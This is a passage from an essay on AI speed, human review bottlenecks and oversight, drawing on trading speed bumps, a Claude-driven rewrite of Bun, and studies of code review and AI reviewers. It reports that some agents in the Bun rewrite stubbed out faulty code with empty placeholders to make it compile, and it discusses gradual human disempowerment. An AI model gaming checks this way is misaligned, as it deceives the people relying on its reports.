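An exchange can reduce this advantage by changing the rule it depends on. Budish and two other economists proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry them out together at a single price. Firms that saw the news from Chicago during the same interval would have to compete on price. A lead of ten microseconds would matter only if the news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of the interval. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that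 a design like this would make immediate trading 17% cheaper for investors.

Some exchanges instead use a speed bump, a short deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX sends orders through about 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to update some of the orders it holds in response to price changes elsewhere, before a fast trader reaches them. Without these updates, the delay would slow everyone and the fastest firm would still be first. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the traders who accept offers, so that whoever made an offer has time to withdraw it. American regulators allowed IEX's delay but rejected another exchange's version in 2020, and there is still no broad agreement about which rules are best.

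A pause can also help when machines act too fast for people to keep up. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated selling set off more selling. A safety system in Chicago then stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. Even after such a short pause, buyers came back and prices began to recover.

All of these measures work because traders have to go through an exchange, and the exchange's rules are set by people, who are slower than the trading programs. A firm that dislikes a speed bump can trade somewhere else, but any orders it sends to that exchange must pass through the cable that delays them.

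### How fast does an AI think?

People often support Premise 1, that a human-like mind could run at a large k, by comparing the speeds of processors and neurons. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, Ege Erdil argued that this comparison is misleading.

A processor ticks about once every nanosecond (a billionth of a second), but it can't do anything useful for an AI in a single tick. Just fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30. A language model also writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the chip has to multiply about 200 large tables of numbers one after another, because each step needs the result of the one before. On the chips of the time, each multiplication took about 100 microseconds if the chip was to work efficiently, so:

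200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

That is close to the speed at which people read. The chip could serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, but none would get an answer sooner. On this account, AI's advantage came more from doing many tasks at once than from thinking fast.

Erdil also compared how much computing brains and AI models do. By one common estimate, a brain does the equivalent of a quadrillion operations a second, about as many as one of the best chips did then. A leading model needed at most a trillion operations for each token, so that much computing could have produced at least 1,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that there was no meaningful sense in which AIs thought faster than people. This second argument is weaker than the first, because how much work a brain does is different from how soon it finishes a thought.

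An AI chip engineer replied that somebody could build a separate circuit for every connection in a model. Such a machine might run about a million times faster than a brain, but it would need about 2,400 times as much hardware as GPT-4 was rumoured to use. Erdil doubted that signals could cross such a large chip quickly enough, so the engineer proposed dividing it into thousands of small ones. But the engineer didn't expect anybody to build it soon. Companies earn more by sharing slower hardware among many users, and extra speed would only have made the models of the time fail sooner, since they tended to go badly wrong within minutes.

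Another reader thought that if AI could do a task at all, it did it far faster than people. Erdil answered that "far faster" covered too wide a range. Computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but a model producing 50 tokens a second writes only about 20 times faster than a person types. In 1997, an ordinary computer could match the best human chess players only if it had much more time. Larger models tend to generate tokens more slowly than smaller ones, so better answers often take longer.

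Erdil was right about the clocks, but the limit of 50 tokens a second didn't last. In May 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens a second from one of Meta's models running on chips designed for speed. By Erdil's conversion, that is a thousand times faster than a person types. That doesn't mean the model's k is 1,000, because it may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once. Comparing how long AI and people take to do the same job is a fairer test.

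### Eleven days in May

Jarred Sumner is the creator of Bun, a popular tool for running programs written in JavaScript. As Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun kept suffering from memory errors that a different programming language, Rust, would catch automatically. Translating its 535,000 lines by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, by his estimate. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days, using up to 64 copies at once of an unreleased Claude model. (Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Sumner works there.)

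Measured in calendar time, the job went about 33 times faster, but each agent's k was much lower. If all 64 agents ran throughout, they worked a total of about 16,900 hours, while three engineers might work 5,400 hours in a year. So an agent got about a third as much done per hour as an engineer would have. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, an average of only 11 a second each.

These averages include a lot of waiting, because the computer's disk sometimes froze for minutes. Fewer than 64 agents may also have been running at times. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 each, which no engineer could keep up for long. Sumner says that "absolutely none of it worked yet" at that stage, and getting it to work took most of the 11 days. The agents' main advantages were their numbers and their ability to work all night, so Bun is a better example of Bostrom's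 collective superintelligence than of a speed superintelligence.

Sumner did little of the programming, but the agents still needed him. Before they started, he spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate one language into the other, then tested the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two others only looked for errors, and a fourth fixed them. When agents began undoing each other's work, Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the faulty parts with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long justification.

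Nobody could have carefully read a million new lines in that time. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, checked that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes, and relied on an existing test suite that makes more than a million checks. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

The later stages went more slowly. The agents' version passed every test by 14 May, but eight weeks later it was still a trial version. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison, 2026) that Sumner had spent much longer promising an account of the rewrite than the rewrite itself took.

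### More code than people can read

Most companies have more people to coordinate than Sumner did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before the company accepts them.

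The company didn't reach the target until the tenth month. He et al. compared developers who had taken up the tools with those who hadn't, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the rise occurred in both groups at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
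| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that got a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment, and the company passed much of the work to AI. By the end, nearly a third of changes had no human reviewer.

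The company didn't undo more of its changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues warn that this measure would miss many defects, as well as code that is getting harder to maintain. A company that removes some human checks and sees no harm in the figures it tracks has little reason to restore the checks, even if problems are building up elsewhere.

When developers change their code more often, the amount of software they release doesn't necessarily rise as much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Developers who used every kind of AI tool recorded changes to their code 180% more often and worked on 50% more projects, but their releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

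The gap is even wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which led to more than eight times as many lines of code but only 20% more releases. The bottleneck formula gives roughly this result if writing code had been a fifth of the work. Demirer and colleagues also estimate that more AI output makes up for very little of a shortage of human effort later in the process. In their model, even unlimited code would increase releases only up to a certain point.

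Another delay comes after release, because people have to want the software. The number of new apps has risen in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps has not. A growing share of new apps have almost no users. Faster programming hasn't given people more time to use apps, and the extra ones may be poor or may take time to find.

Scientists face similar delays. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, and many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI isn't helping as much in the laboratory, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts that checking will be the next big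 problem, because agents can propose ideas much faster than anyone can test them.

### When a machine can do the checking

People hold up the work much less when a computer can check it. In mathematics, a small program can check each step of a proof written in a suitable language. Writing a proof in that much detail used to be slow. A team led by Georges Gonthier took six years to do it for the odd order theorem, an important result in algebra, and finished in 2012. AI systems can now write such proofs too, and however fast they do it, nobody has to read every line to know that the proof is correct.

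People still have to choose the theorem and make sure that the version written for the computer states it correctly. Sumner's tests served a similar purpose to a proof checker in the Bun rewrite, though they are less reliable, as the 19 faults show.

Most work has no such test. No program can prove that a research question is worth asking, or that a report has picked out the important findings. An agent might reuse an old idea or settle for its first attempt, and somebody would have to notice. Language models can judge some of this, but they tend to rate their own output above equally good work by others.

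That bias matters a lot if agents are going to check other agents. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. When AI reviewers made a criticism that the human reviewers hadn't, it was correct about 82% of the time. But three AI reviewers together found only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans. Running more copies of an AI therefore adds fewer new points of view than hiring more people.

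These results complicate premise 1. Agents can already work very fast on tasks they do well, and teams of them can finish a year's work in days, but when an agent lacks judgement, extra speed mostly gives people more to check. Nobody has yet demonstrated a mind that matches a good human researcher in every respect and also runs at k = 1,000.

### The scarce step

What has happened to reviewers can be interpreted in two ways. The hopeful interpretation is that people become more valuable as everything around them speeds up. If a company can produce code almost for free, it will pay well for people who can tell which code is worth having. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests that companies move people towards the later stages of a project, such as merging changes and maintaining finished products. Scientists still seem to feel that AI needs their attention. *Science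 at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) looked at how 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests, and more often when the work required more expertise.

On the other interpretation, a slow step is a disadvantage that competitors will try to remove. Demirer also advises managers to look for places where people spend too much time and see whether AI could help, including with approvals. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers, because one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a round of submissions.

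Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that relies on taxing their wages. On this account, people could lose control without any AI seizing power. Companies and ministries would hand one task after another to AI because it did them better or more cheaply, and those that refused would fall behind. As people lost economic influence, they would also find it harder to pass laws to protect themselves.

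Speed is only part of that argument. A tireless AI that thought no faster than a person could also replace workers if it cost little enough, as ems do in Hanson's em economy because they are cheap to copy. But speed gives companies a reason to remove even people with excellent judgement. A reviewer who is right every time can still hold up AI agents by taking a day to approve a change they wrote in a minute.

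Both interpretations seem to be true of the company that He and colleagues studied. Its reviewers were in such demand that their workload doubled, and the company turned to AI reviewers because it was short of human ones. A shortage of workers can raise their pay, but it also gives employers more reason to replace them. How long human reviewers stay valuable will depend largely on how soon machines can judge the work reliably. Mathematicians who check proofs line by line may lose that job well before editors who decide which results are interesting lose theirs.

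People could keep some of these steps by law even after machines no longer needed them. A software company that chooses to have a person read every change is delayed while its rivals are not, whereas a speed bump on an exchange makes all the traders there wait. Governments have solved a similar problem with medicines. A drug company doesn't lose its market by waiting for a trial to finish, because its rivals have to wait too, including foreign companies that want to sell the drug in that country.
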